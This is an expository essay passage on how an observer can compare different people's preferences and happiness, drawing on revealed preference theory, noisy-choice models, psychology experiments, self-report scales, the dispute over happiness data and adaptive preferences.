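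The tests of empathic accuracy described earlier don't show how often this happens. Tests that use correlations can't detect it, because tripling all of the target's ratings doesn't change the correlation. A test that measures the size of Ann's errors would do better, but only if Ira and Jill mean the same thing by a rating of +6.

Ann can still compare her friends' gains correctly even if she misjudges how strongly each friend feels. If both feel everything twice as strongly as she does, she will underestimate both gains by half and still choose correctly. She can also be wrong about the ratio between their units, as long as she is right about whether it is above 2. Observers can therefore make many comparisons reliably if strength of feeling doesn't vary much between people, or if one person obviously has far more at stake.

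Simulation is least reliable when the observer shares one target's tastes but not the other's. Ann enjoys concerts but hates spicy food, so she will probably underestimate how much Jill values the curry. An observer who compares people this way will tend to favour those who resemble her.

Harsanyi accepted that empathy has a limit here. If people claimed to get great pleasure from a very esoteric form of abstract art that gave him none, he might be unable to tell whether they did or were deceiving themselves. He thought few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. That may be true of decisions about hunger or disease, but people also differ sharply over chilli, sad music and roller coasters, so such cases aren't rare in everyday life.

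Rossi (2014) assesses Goldman's arguments for reliability and concludes that, under certain conditions, a scientifically acceptable solution may be possible. One condition must be that observers and targets respond with similar strength once the observer has allowed for their different tastes. Goldman therefore needs an assumption close to Harsanyi's similarity postulate, but his has the advantage that scientists might be able to test it, by finding out whether the processes that produce feelings work alike in different people.

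### Whether understanding someone already involves comparison

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that observers can't avoid this assumption. Gandjour explains that Davidson thought people make sense of what others do by projecting some of their own beliefs and desires onto them. If so, anyone who has understood Ira and Jill has already used her own mind as a common standard, and needs no further step to compare their preferences.

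Weintraub objected in 1998 that this doesn't tell an interpreter whose preferences are stronger. At most, it forces her to assume that everyone's utilities cover the same range, much as the zero-one rule does. If Jill feels everything more strongly, the interpreter will miss it.

Rossi tried to repair the argument in 2011. He argued that people interpret one another using a principle of similarity, the belief that others would form the same preferences they themselves would in the same circumstances. If this belief is justified and covers the strength of preferences, then comparisons of strength can be justified too. Harsanyi had defended a similar assumption as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. Rossi's argument is more ambitious because it makes the assumption a condition of understanding other people at all.

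Gandjour objects that the principle starts from people in the same circumstances, whereas an observer usually has to compare people in different ones. In those cases, Rossi's account gives the observer only ratios within each person's preferences. Suppose Ann learns which outcomes leave Ira and Jill indifferent, and sets those at 0. She can now say that each of them wants one thing, say, three times as much as another. But those ratios stay the same if she triples every value on Jill's scale, so she still can't choose between the concert and the curry. She could imagine Jill with Ira's history, who by Rossi's principle would want things as strongly as Ira does. But she would then have to compare the imaginary Jill with the real one, and Broome's example of age shows that preferences alone don't provide a scale for comparing a person before and after a change in what shapes her tastes.

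Whether Davidson was right depends on how much an interpreter has to explain. If Ann only wants to predict what Jill will choose, she doesn't have to decide how strongly Jill feels, because every scale that fits Jill's choices gives the same predictions. But people also try to understand one another's tears and outbursts. If Jill cries when the restaurant is shut, whereas Ira only shrugs when the pianist falls ill, Ann will naturally conclude that the curry mattered more to Jill than the concert did to Ira. To conclude this, she has to assume that Jill and Ira cry at about the same level of disappointment, and she was badly wrong when she made a similar assumption about Ben's grimace.

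## Reading preferences from choices

Ann misreads tears and grimaces when she is wrong about how a person shows their feelings. She can avoid this by watching what people choose. Even if she dislikes chilli and can't imagine liking it, she can see that Ben ordered the hot curry when he could have had the mild one for the same price.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from consumers' choices whether a price change had left them better off. In 1949 Ian Little, whom Martins quotes, thought the approach was scientifically more respectable than older theories because it could explain consistent behaviour "without reference to anything other than behavior".

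### What consistent choices establish

Suppose that in January a curry costs £10 and a beer £4, and Ben spends £50 on three curries and five beers. In February a curry costs £8 and a beer £5, and he spends £52 on four of each. He could have bought January's basket again for £49, so he has revealed that he prefers February's. He is therefore better off than in January by his own ranking.

In March a curry costs £4 and a beer £6. If Ben pays £42 for January's basket when February's would cost £40, his purchases contradict each other. A contradiction can also run through a longer chain, in which he reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what follows from this axiom. Afriat proved the central result in 1967. If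 a record of purchases contains no such cycle, some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains every purchase in it. The theory of utility maximisation therefore predicts only that such a record will contain no cycles.

The theorem doesn't pick out a single utility function, since many will usually fit the same purchases. It also assumes that the buyer would always rather have more. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some assumption of this kind, every record of purchases, even a perfectly consistent one, fits a person who is indifferent between all baskets.

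Economists and philosophers disagree about what choices reveal. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts behaviourists, who think preferences only summarise patterns of choice, with mentalists, who think they are states of mind. Mentalists point out that people seem to have preferences between things they can't choose, such as winning one lottery prize or another. The extended preferences of the last section are an extreme case, since Ann can never choose to be Jill. Ann can side with the behaviourists if she only wants to predict Ben's orders, but to find out whether he enjoys the curry, she has to treat his orders as evidence of a state of mind.

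### The second plate

For an observer with the right figures about faces, Ben's grimace left a 40 per cent chance that he likes the curry. He then orders a second plate. Suppose that people who like the dish order again half the time, and people who dislike it do so 5 per cent of the time. The chance that he likes it is now

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.20 / 0.23 ≈ 0.87.

If he stops at one plate, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

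The second plate is strong evidence that a customer likes the dish, because people who like it order a second plate ten times as often as people who don't. A grimace is weaker evidence of dislike, because it is only one and a half times as common among people who dislike the dish as among people who like it. Ann can estimate how often each group orders a second plate without imagining the taste, but she needs to already know whether some customers like the dish, perhaps because they told her.

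Ben's choices can also correct her mistake about his face. When she assumed that people who like the curry hardly ever grimace, she put the chance that Ben likes it at 5 per cent. If he takes a second plate, the chance rises to 36 per cent. If he takes a second plate again on his next visit, and she ignores his face that time, it rises to 85 per cent.

### Choices with noise

A common model derives such figures from utilities. It assumes that people usually choose the better option, but not always. If *u*ᵢ is the utility of option *i*, the probability that a person chooses it is

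*P*(*i*) = exp(*b* × *u*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*b* × *u*ₖ),

where the sum covers every option on offer. The number *b* measures how closely his choices follow his utilities. When *b* is 0, he is equally likely to choose anything, and as *b* grows he almost always takes the best. Economists have widely used a version of this model to infer consumers' preferences, as Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) note in *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*.

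With only two dishes to choose from, the model implies that

ln[*P*(hot) / *P*(mild)] = *b* × [*u*(hot) − *u*(mild)].

If Ben takes the hot curry 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side must equal ln 9, or about 2.2. He could have a *b* of 1 and a utility gap of 2.2, meaning he cares moderately and chooses carefully, or a *b* of 0.22 and a gap of 10, meaning he cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. Ann could use more observations to estimate the 2.2 more accurately, but not to determine *b* and the utility gap separately.

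She therefore can't compare how much Ben and Carl care. Carl takes the hot curry 73 per cent of the time, so his product is 1. Ben may care 2.2 times as much as Carl, or they may care equally and Carl attends less closely to the menu. The unit of utility is as arbitrary here as it was for Ira and Jill.

Ann can still compare Ben's preferences with one another, as long as his *b* stays the same. If he takes mild curry over plain rice 63 per cent of the time, that product is 0.53, about a quarter of 2.2. The step from mild to hot is then about four times the step from rice to mild, which matches his choices among lotteries. The model also predicts that he will take hot curry over rice 94 per cent of the time, which Ann can check.

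### How people read one another's choices

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people reason backwards through such a model, with *b* in effect set at 1. *Social cognition*, a textbook chapter by Jern, gives a simple example. Rue chooses a bag containing a peach, an apple and an orange over a single banana. Jules chooses a single peach over a bag containing an apple, an orange and a banana. If every fruit is worth 1 to them, the model gives Rue's choice a probability of 0.88 and Jules's a probability of 0.12. If a peach is worth 4 and the other fruits 1, the probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.73.

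Jules's choice is six times as probable if she prizes peaches as if she doesn't, whereas Rue's is only slightly more probable if she does. An observer who started with even odds would now be 86 per cent sure that Jules prizes peaches, but only 53 per cent sure that Rue does.

In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person making it liked a particular sweet. For about half the students, the options were sets of electric shocks, and the students judged how well the person tolerated a particular shock. The model's rankings correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tried a version that considered only how probable the choice would be if the person liked that sweet best. Its rankings for sweets correlated with the human ranking at −0.51, largely because it did not account for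 other explanations, such as the person being offered only one bag, which they would take whatever they liked.

The students agreed less about the shocks. For 21 of the 39 students whose rankings the researchers kept, a rule based on a single feature of the choice fit their rankings better than the model did, though the best feature differed between students. People may reason differently about someone who is choosing the least bad option.

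The second experiment, with 160 people online, included a puzzle that the psychologist Darren Newtson had left open in 1974. In it, Lee picks a bag containing sweet X and one other sweet, and turns down two bags of two sweets each. Rachel picks a bag containing only X, and turns down two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets to get X, but he also got another sweet with it. Participants thought that Rachel liked X more, as Newtson's had. The model gives the same result. Even someone who loved X might pass up Lee's bag, because the sweets in another bag could add up to more, so his choice depends less on how much he likes X.

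In the third experiment, 30 people judged that making the same choice several times was stronger evidence of a preference than making it once. If people always took the best option, repeating a choice would add no evidence, so the participants evidently expected some noise in people's choices.

All the choosers were imaginary, so the experiments show how people infer preferences but not how often they are right. The model can also make mistakes that a sensible observer would not. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and values them equally. The model predicts that he will drive half the time. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the model lowers this to a third, even though the colour makes no difference to him. It therefore treats a decision to drive as stronger evidence that he likes driving.

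Jern and colleagues gave participants no information about which sweets people generally like. Outside the laboratory, observers start with a guess, and the researchers suggest that observers may base it on their own tastes. They cite a study by Yesim Orhun and Oleg Urminsky, in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced what they thought others felt about those candidates, even others who had voted differently. Projection can therefore affect how an observer interprets a choice. If Ann started at 10 per cent instead of 50 because she dislikes hot food herself, she would end at 43 per cent instead of 87 after the grimace and the second plate.

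### Politeness, principle and ignorance

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that people choose things for reasons other than liking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. She wants to leave some fruit for the others, which explains both choices, even though they look like a change of mind about apples.

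In another example, a visitor stays for tea instead of going home. On his next visit the host offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his host from the offer.

An observer can make these choices consistent by describing the options in more detail, so that taking the last piece of fruit is a different option from taking one of two. But if every change in the menu creates new options, no two choices can conflict, and requiring consistency rules nothing out. Ann has to decide which differences matter to Erna. She can't learn this from Erna's choices alone, but she may be able to work it out by imagining herself as a guest who doesn't want to seem greedy.

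Sen's criticism applies beyond manners, because people also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice, or commitment to a tradition or moral principle. According to the encyclopedia, preferences can't be closely tied to both choice and welfare. If "preference" includes everything that moves Erna to choose, she prefers to go without the apple, and satisfying that preference may leave her hungry. If it includes only what benefits her, her choice was poor evidence of what she preferred. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, attributes both interpretations to Sen and rejects expected benefit as a definition of preference.

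Choices also depend on beliefs. If Ben orders the prawns without knowing that they are old, his order doesn't show that he likes old prawns. In more complicated choices, such as what to study at university, a person may choose mainly for the results she expects. A student who enrols in law may love the subject, or she may dislike it and overestimate what lawyers earn. Ann can't tell which from the enrolment alone. She needs to know what the student believed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask.

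### Wanting without liking

Ann may know that Ben isn't being polite and that he knows what is in the curry, but he may still not enjoy it. The amnesiac patient described by Kahneman and colleagues forgot his shocks, but according to Berridge's theory, even someone with a normal memory can want something without liking it.

This changes how much a second plate should count as evidence that someone likes the curry. Suppose the smell of frying spices makes everybody at the table want more, so that 60 per cent of those who like the curry order again, and 30 per cent of those who don't. A second plate now raises the chance that Ben likes it only from 40 to 57 per cent.

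Repeated choices don't solve this problem if the same craving drives all of them. An addict may choose a drug over everything else every day for years. His choices pass the consistency test, and the noisy-choice model assigns the drug a very high utility. That number correctly predicts his choices, but an observer who took it as a measure of pleasure could be completely wrong. Similarly, Dana's choice of the whip fits all three accounts of how the evening feels to her.

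Ann should discount a second plate this heavily only if she has an independent reason to suspect a craving, such as Ben telling her that he keeps ordering food he doesn't enjoy.

### The same choices from opposite preferences

Ann has assumed throughout that people tend to choose what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that she can't derive this assumption from behaviour. They write about how machines could learn human preferences, but their argument applies to any observer.

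One model describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function measures how good each act is for the person in each situation. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation still has to work out which *p* and *R* produced that behaviour.

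Any reward function will fit if she pairs it with a suitable planner. In particular, let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

Ben would order the same dishes whether he loves hot curry and chooses what he loves, or hates it and reliably chooses what he hates, so we can't tell which is true from his orders alone. The noisy-choice model has the same problem, because (−*b*) × (−*u*) equals *b* × *u*.

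Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, and have worked out that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. In this situation the two goals are exact opposites. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she was trying to get what she wanted.

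Preferring simpler hypotheses helps in many problems, which might seem a reason to reject the perverse Ben as needlessly complicated. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that this preference helps in learning to classify examples. If every possible pattern is equally likely, no method does better than any other on average, but if simpler patterns are more likely, some methods do.

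Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for preferences. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the ordinary Ben into a program for the perverse one, so the two are almost equally long. Some explanations are even simpler. In one, Ben has no preferences and just behaves as he does. In another, whatever he does at each moment is exactly what he wants, so he never makes a mistake. Both need little more than a description of his behaviour, and no explanation of that behaviour can be much shorter.

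A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must include how strongly each of Ben's biases affects him. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

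Adding two minus signs makes a program longer, and if every extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. This penalty favors the ordinary Ben only if his program is the shorter one. A programming language can express "choose the worst" as briefly as "choose the best", so the extra bits may count against either version of Ben. The length of a program also depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some artificial languages.

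We break the tie by assuming that people are more likely to choose something the more they value it, which in the noisy-choice model means that *b* is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

A positive *b* rules out the perverse Ben, but it doesn't account for systematic mistakes. If Ben orders too much at every meal, Ann will conclude from the noisy-choice model that he likes feeling uncomfortably full. She also has to assume something about the mistakes people make.

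The tie between the two Bens follows from the definitions, so later work can't remove it. Later work could still show that a weak assumption is enough in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, as a promising first attempt. Its program starts by assuming that people are noisily rational, then adjusts its model of how they plan to fit their systematic errors. This makes the result less discouraging for anyone trying to learn preferences, but the method still relies on an assumption that didn't come from behaviour.

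Ann's own experience supports the assumption that people choose what they like, because she knows that she usually orders what she likes. If she assumes the same of Ben, she is projecting, but only the link between liking and choosing, which people are much more likely to share than a taste for chilli.

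## Asking people: self-reports and the problem of scales

Ben's orders alone can't show whether he loves the curry or reliably chooses what he hates, but Ann can ask him. She still has to assume that he is honest and uses words as she does, but she doesn't have to imagine enjoying the heat. In the couples experiment, asking a partner worked far better than imagining the partner's day.

If Ben says he likes the curry, Ann still doesn't know how much he likes it, or whether Carl likes it more. To find out, researchers usually ask people for a number, but it is hard to tell what a number means to the person who gives it.

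### Choices, moments and memories

Ann could ask Ben what he would choose. Like his orders, his answer (a stated preference) is evidence of decision utility, but it can also cover choices that no restaurant offers. (Questions about ideal affect are similar, since they ask which feelings people want.) But Ben may be wrong about what he would do, like the people who overestimated their willingness to dance in front of an audience.

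Or she could ask him how pleasant the curry is while he eats it. A rating in the moment is the most direct report of experienced utility because it doesn't depend on memory. It could also show whether Dana enjoys being whipped, which her choices didn't show. But asking may change the experience, and the rating leaves out anything Dana values without feeling it at the time, such as having proved that she can bear it.

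Ratings after the event depend on memory. Kahneman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by its worst moment and its end, with little regard for how long it lasted.

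Surveys often ask people to evaluate their whole lives. In one common question, people place themselves on a ladder whose top is "the best possible life for you". Their answers depend on what they think is possible as well as on how they feel. In slides from 2024, Prati and Senik describe a further problem when people rate their past. They forget they have since got used to better things, and judge their old circumstances by what they hope for now.

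Small changes in wording can also change what a question measures. A long-running American survey asks people, "Taken all together, how would you say things are these days", and then whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Husser and Fernandez ran five survey experiments and concluded in *We Are Happier than We Realize* that the answers are more likely to reflect satisfaction with the state of the world than with one's own life. In almost every year, the survey has also asked this question after one about marriage, which may lead people to give their marriages more weight in their answers.

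### What an 8 means

Suppose Ira and Jill both rate their evening 8 out of 10. A simple model of how each of them arrives at the number is

rating = *c* + *d* × feeling,

where *c* and *d* may differ between people. Someone with a high *c* gives high numbers to everything. Someone with a high *d* changes her rating a lot when her feelings change a little.

If Ira's *c* is 0 and his *d* is 1, a rating of 8 from him stands for a feeling of 8. If Jill's *c* is 2 and her *d* is 0.5, a rating of 8 from her stands for a feeling of 12, because 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. If both ratings then rise to 9, Ira's feeling has grown by 1 and Jill's by 2.

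Ann can remove *c*, but not *d*, by looking only at changes in each person's ratings. She needs to know *d* to decide whether the concert would do Ira more good than the curry would do Jill. She can't work it out from the ratings alone, so she has to find something she can assume is the same for both of them.

The formula is also too simple to describe how some people answer. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents use only a few of the numbers on the scale, and that less educated people do this more. Researchers had not allowed for this pattern, so they had underestimated how much income adds to life satisfaction.

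### Matching a taste to a sound

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk faced this problem when she compared people's sense of taste. Her paper *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (2000) describes supertasters, who experience tastes unusually intensely. They also feel more burn from a bowl of chilli, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*. If Ann is a supertaster and Ben isn't, they may both rate the curry's burn 8 out of 10 even though her mouth burns far more than his.

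Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (2004) that the intensity people mean by a label such as "very strong" depends on what they are rating. A very strong smell of roses is much less intense than a very strong headache. Similarly, a supertaster may use "very strong" for a more intense taste than other people do, because she experiences a wider range of taste intensities.

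In magnitude matching, people rate the taste and a sensation of another kind, such as the loudness of a tone, on one scale. Say that Ann rates the burn 8 and the tone 4, while Ben rates both 8. If a rating of 0 means no sensation for both of them, then *c* is 0, and *d* cancels when we divide one rating by the other:

Ann: burn / loudness = 8/4 = 2

Ben: burn / loudness = 8/8 = 1.

If the tone sounds equally loud to both of them, the curry burns Ann twice as much as it burns Ben. Part of their disagreement about the dish may then come from how much it burns each of them, rather than how much each likes pain. Ben might dislike the curry too if it burned him that much.

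The method assumes that how loud a tone sounds to people doesn't vary with their sensitivity to taste. If Ann hears the tone 1.5 times as loud as Ben does, the curry burns her three times as much as it burns him. If she hears it half as loud, it burns them equally. The assumption is reasonable for taste, since people's tongues can differ without their ears differing. But *d* cancels for loudness too, so we can't use the ratings to check the assumption. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports*, Bartoshuk herself doubts that anyone will find a genuine standard.

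The choice of scale affects what researchers conclude about people's pleasures. On ordinary scales, obese people seem to like sweetness no more than other people do. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006) argue in *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity* that this comparison is invalid, because a person's experience of sweet things affects what she means by "extremely". They recommend rating sweetness alongside experiences unrelated to food.

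This could help Ann compare how much Ben and Carl like the curry, but it wouldn't help with Jill if she feels everything three times as strongly as Ira. Jill would also feel whatever Ann chose as the standard three times as strongly, so her ratios would look normal.

### Imaginary people and grey circles

In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues proposed a different standard, the anchoring vignette. People rate themselves and some imaginary people described in a few sentences. If Ira gives an imaginary woman a 6 and Jill gives the same woman a 4, Ann can conclude that Jill is the stricter judge and adjust Jill's rating of herself upwards.

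The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the imaginary person as for themselves (response consistency). It also assumes that everyone understands the imaginary person's situation in the same way, apart from random error (vignette equivalence).

The economist Angus Deaton doubted that people understand the situation in the same way. A description of a few sentences leaves a lot out, and readers may fill the gaps from their own lives. They may also differ in how much they feel for the imaginary person, or be unable to imagine a life very different from their own. King's method would then depend on the same kind of empathy it was meant to replace.

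Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found some evidence for this worry. They asked 3,358 American online workers to rate 33 aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100, along with several imaginary situations and some simple pictures. People who rated their own lives higher also tended to rate the imaginary situations higher, with a correlation of 0.39, but the correlation for the pictures was only 0.12.

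The instructions had told people to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same, so some projection was to be expected. But the correlations were almost identical in a second survey that asked about other people's lives without this instruction, which suggests that people fill the gaps from their own lives anyway. Another possible explanation is that people have particular habits when they rate well-being that they don't follow when they rate pictures.

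The pictures themselves avoid Deaton's objection, because they leave nothing to fill in. One question showed a grey circle and asked how dark it was. Benjamin and colleagues call such items calibration questions, meaning questions whose true answer should be the same for everyone. Suppose the average person rates a light circle 30 and a dark one 70. Ben rates them 40 and 60, so relative to the average person,

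*d* = (60 − 40) / (70 − 30) = 0.5 and *c* = 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 25.

If Ben rates his life 60, the average person would have rated it (60 − 25)/0.5 = 70. Carl, who uses more of the scale, rates the circles 20 and 80. His *d* is 1.5 and his *c* is −25, so a life rating of 80 from him also translates to 70.

Answers contain too much random error to adjust one person's ratings reliably for scale use with a few questions, so Benjamin and colleagues adjusted statistics for whole groups. After they allowed for random errors and differences in scale use, the variance of reported well-being fell by more than half. The adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction related to characteristics such as age and income, but it did change some of these relationships for anxiety. It also brought people's ratings of their own height from 0 to 100 closer in line with their height in ordinary units, which suggests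 that it corrects real distortions in the ratings.

They estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use come from habits that apply to any question. The rest is specific to the question's topic and can't be measured with circles. In comments on the paper, Caspar Kaiser (2026) notes that we don't yet know whether the results hold in other cultures.

Circles also can't show how strongly a person feels. Jill may rate them exactly as Ira does and still imagine a more intense feeling than he does as the "highest level possible" of happiness.

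### The dispute over happiness data

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, a researcher might not be able to tell which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose everyone in group A answers "pretty happy", while in group B 60 per cent answer "not too happy" and 40 per cent answer "very happy". If the three answers count as 0, 1 and 2, A averages 1 and B averages 0.8. But if the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy" is twice the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy", the answers should count as 0, 1 and 3, and B averages 1.2 while A still averages 1.

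Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects almost all research on average happiness. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean *m* and variance *v*. But the answers fit just as well if we replace each person's happiness *h* with exp(*kh*), where *k* is positive, since everyone keeps the same place in the ranking. The group's average then becomes

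exp(*km* + *k*²*v*/2).

A larger variance now raises the average. Let one group have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, and another a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.2. The first group is happier on the original scale, but the two are equal when

*k* = 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) / (1.2 − 1) = 1,

and the second is happier for any larger *k*. For comparison, Bond and Lang (2018) calculate in an appendix that a *k* of about 1.29 would make happiness as unevenly distributed as American incomes. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller variance, a similar stretch in the other direction reverses the ranking.

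They reversed nine well-known results in this way, including findings about marriage, children and disability, though some were harder to reverse than others. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness in the United States has not risen with average income even though richer Americans are happier than poorer ones. A stretch of 0.68 removed the negative relationship between national income and happiness, but the relationship became reliably positive only at 2.25, which is more extreme than the inequality of American wealth.

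One reply is to compare medians instead of averages, as *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes. The middle person in group A is pretty happy and the middle person in group B is not too happy, whatever numbers we attach to the answers. This gives a definite ranking, but not the one Ann needs if she wants to do the most good in total, because the median doesn't reflect how happy the happiest 40 per cent of group B are.

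In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) looked instead at whether ratings predict what people do. They used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People who were less satisfied with their homes, partners, jobs or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a large set of facts such as income, education and family size, though often only slightly. Each step down the scale also raised the chance of leaving by a similar amount. Kaiser and Oswald concluded that people seem to have a reliable numerical scale for their feelings.

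Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, call this conclusion unwarranted. They argue that the number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict heart disease, because it is related to age, but doesn't measure health. They are right that prediction alone doesn't show what a number measures. The comparison is a little unfair, since asking people how they feel about their jobs is an obvious way to find out, and record collections have no such connection with health.

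The near-linear pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it relates ratings to actions without measuring the feeling behind them. If ratings rise with the square root of the feeling, and the chance of quitting falls with the square root of the feeling, plotting one against the other still gives a straight line. Kaiser and Oswald's main analyses also compared each person with herself at other times, so they don't show whether Ira's 8 means the same as Jill's.

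*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings come to having equal steps, rather than whether the steps are exactly equal. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, latest version June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure this. They had people in Britain and the United States rate their lives from 0 to 10, then move the numbers along a line to show the spacing they had in mind. Unevenness averaged 0.17 on a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale. More than a third of people said they had intended the steps to be equal.

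By the same measure, the labels 0, 1 and 3 score 0.33. The ranking of groups A and B reverses when "pretty happy" lies less than 40 per cent of the way up the scale, which corresponds to a score above 0.2. That is slightly more unevenness than people typically reported.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers. If any increasing set of labels is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign. If unevenness is limited to 0.2, about 25 per cent can, but almost none of the main findings that were originally statistically significant can. Bond and Lang are therefore right that such reversals are logically possible, but most well-supported findings about what makes people more or less satisfied seem to hold.

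Estimates of relative size are less reliable. The estimated extra income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even with plausible labels, and Ann's choice between the concert and the curry depends on a relative size of this kind. The sliders also rely on people being able to report how they use numbers, although a check comparing people's ratings of their height with their actual height gave a similar figure of 0.14.

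The meaning of a rating can also change over time. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that when living conditions improve, people expect more from "the best possible life", so the same rating stands for a better life than it used to. They adjusted old American data using people's ratings of their own past, and concluded that well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The accuracy of the adjustment depends on people's memories, which Prati and Senik had previously described as unreliable.

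*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test. If people have stretched the scale, a one-point drop now reflects a different change in feeling, so the link between ratings and big decisions such as leaving a job should have weakened. The test would miss the stretching if people's standards for staying have also risen. Someone who now needs a better job to rate it a 7 may also need a better job to stay.

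### Contentment with deprivation

Suppose Rosa, whose family never let her go to school, rates her life 8 on the ladder. If she has never thought of school as possible for her, "the best possible life for you" may not include it, so her 8 would be measured against a lower standard. She may also have stopped wanting what she couldn't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less and from changing one's mind through experience.

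Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows rated their health higher because they had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier.

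The widows' answers are poor evidence of their health, because a doctor can check a person's health without asking how she feels. They may still be good evidence of how the widows felt. A woman who has got used to being tired may be ill but content, and Ann would be wrong to tell her she is secretly miserable.

A report can also be poor evidence of what someone would choose if she knew more. Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently did not protest until they learned from a government programme that their situation was unhealthy and could be changed. Their earlier acceptance showed little about whether they would want clean water once they knew they could have it. If Rosa's husband is listening when she answers, or if she has been told that school makes women ill, her 8 is also weak evidence.

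But a preference isn't suspect merely because circumstances shaped it. Ben likes chillies because he grew up eating them, and nobody doubts that he really enjoys them. If Ann dismisses Rosa's answer just because she herself would be miserable without an education, she is projecting, as she did when she thought Ben was suffering.

Observers often give too little weight to what ill and disabled people report about their own lives, as Walsh and Ayton's participants did with people who had health conditions. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to treating disabled people's contentment as an adaptive preference, because this assumes from the start that disability makes a life worse. People who became disabled as adults have also lived without the disability, so ignorance of what they are missing can't explain their contentment.

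Ann therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from her own reaction. She could ask women who started school as adults whether they would give it up, though they may have adapted to their new lives as Rosa has to hers. Better still, she could ask Rosa when Rosa knows what school involves and can go without being punished for it.

Sen and Nussbaum also argue that health, education and the freedom to choose are valuable even to someone who doesn't miss them. Ann can support a school for that reason and still believe Rosa's rating of 8. But if Rosa understands the offer, is free to accept it and says no, Ann can't claim to know that Rosa really wants to go. She can only say that she thinks Rosa would have a better life if she went.

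## Measuring the body and the brain

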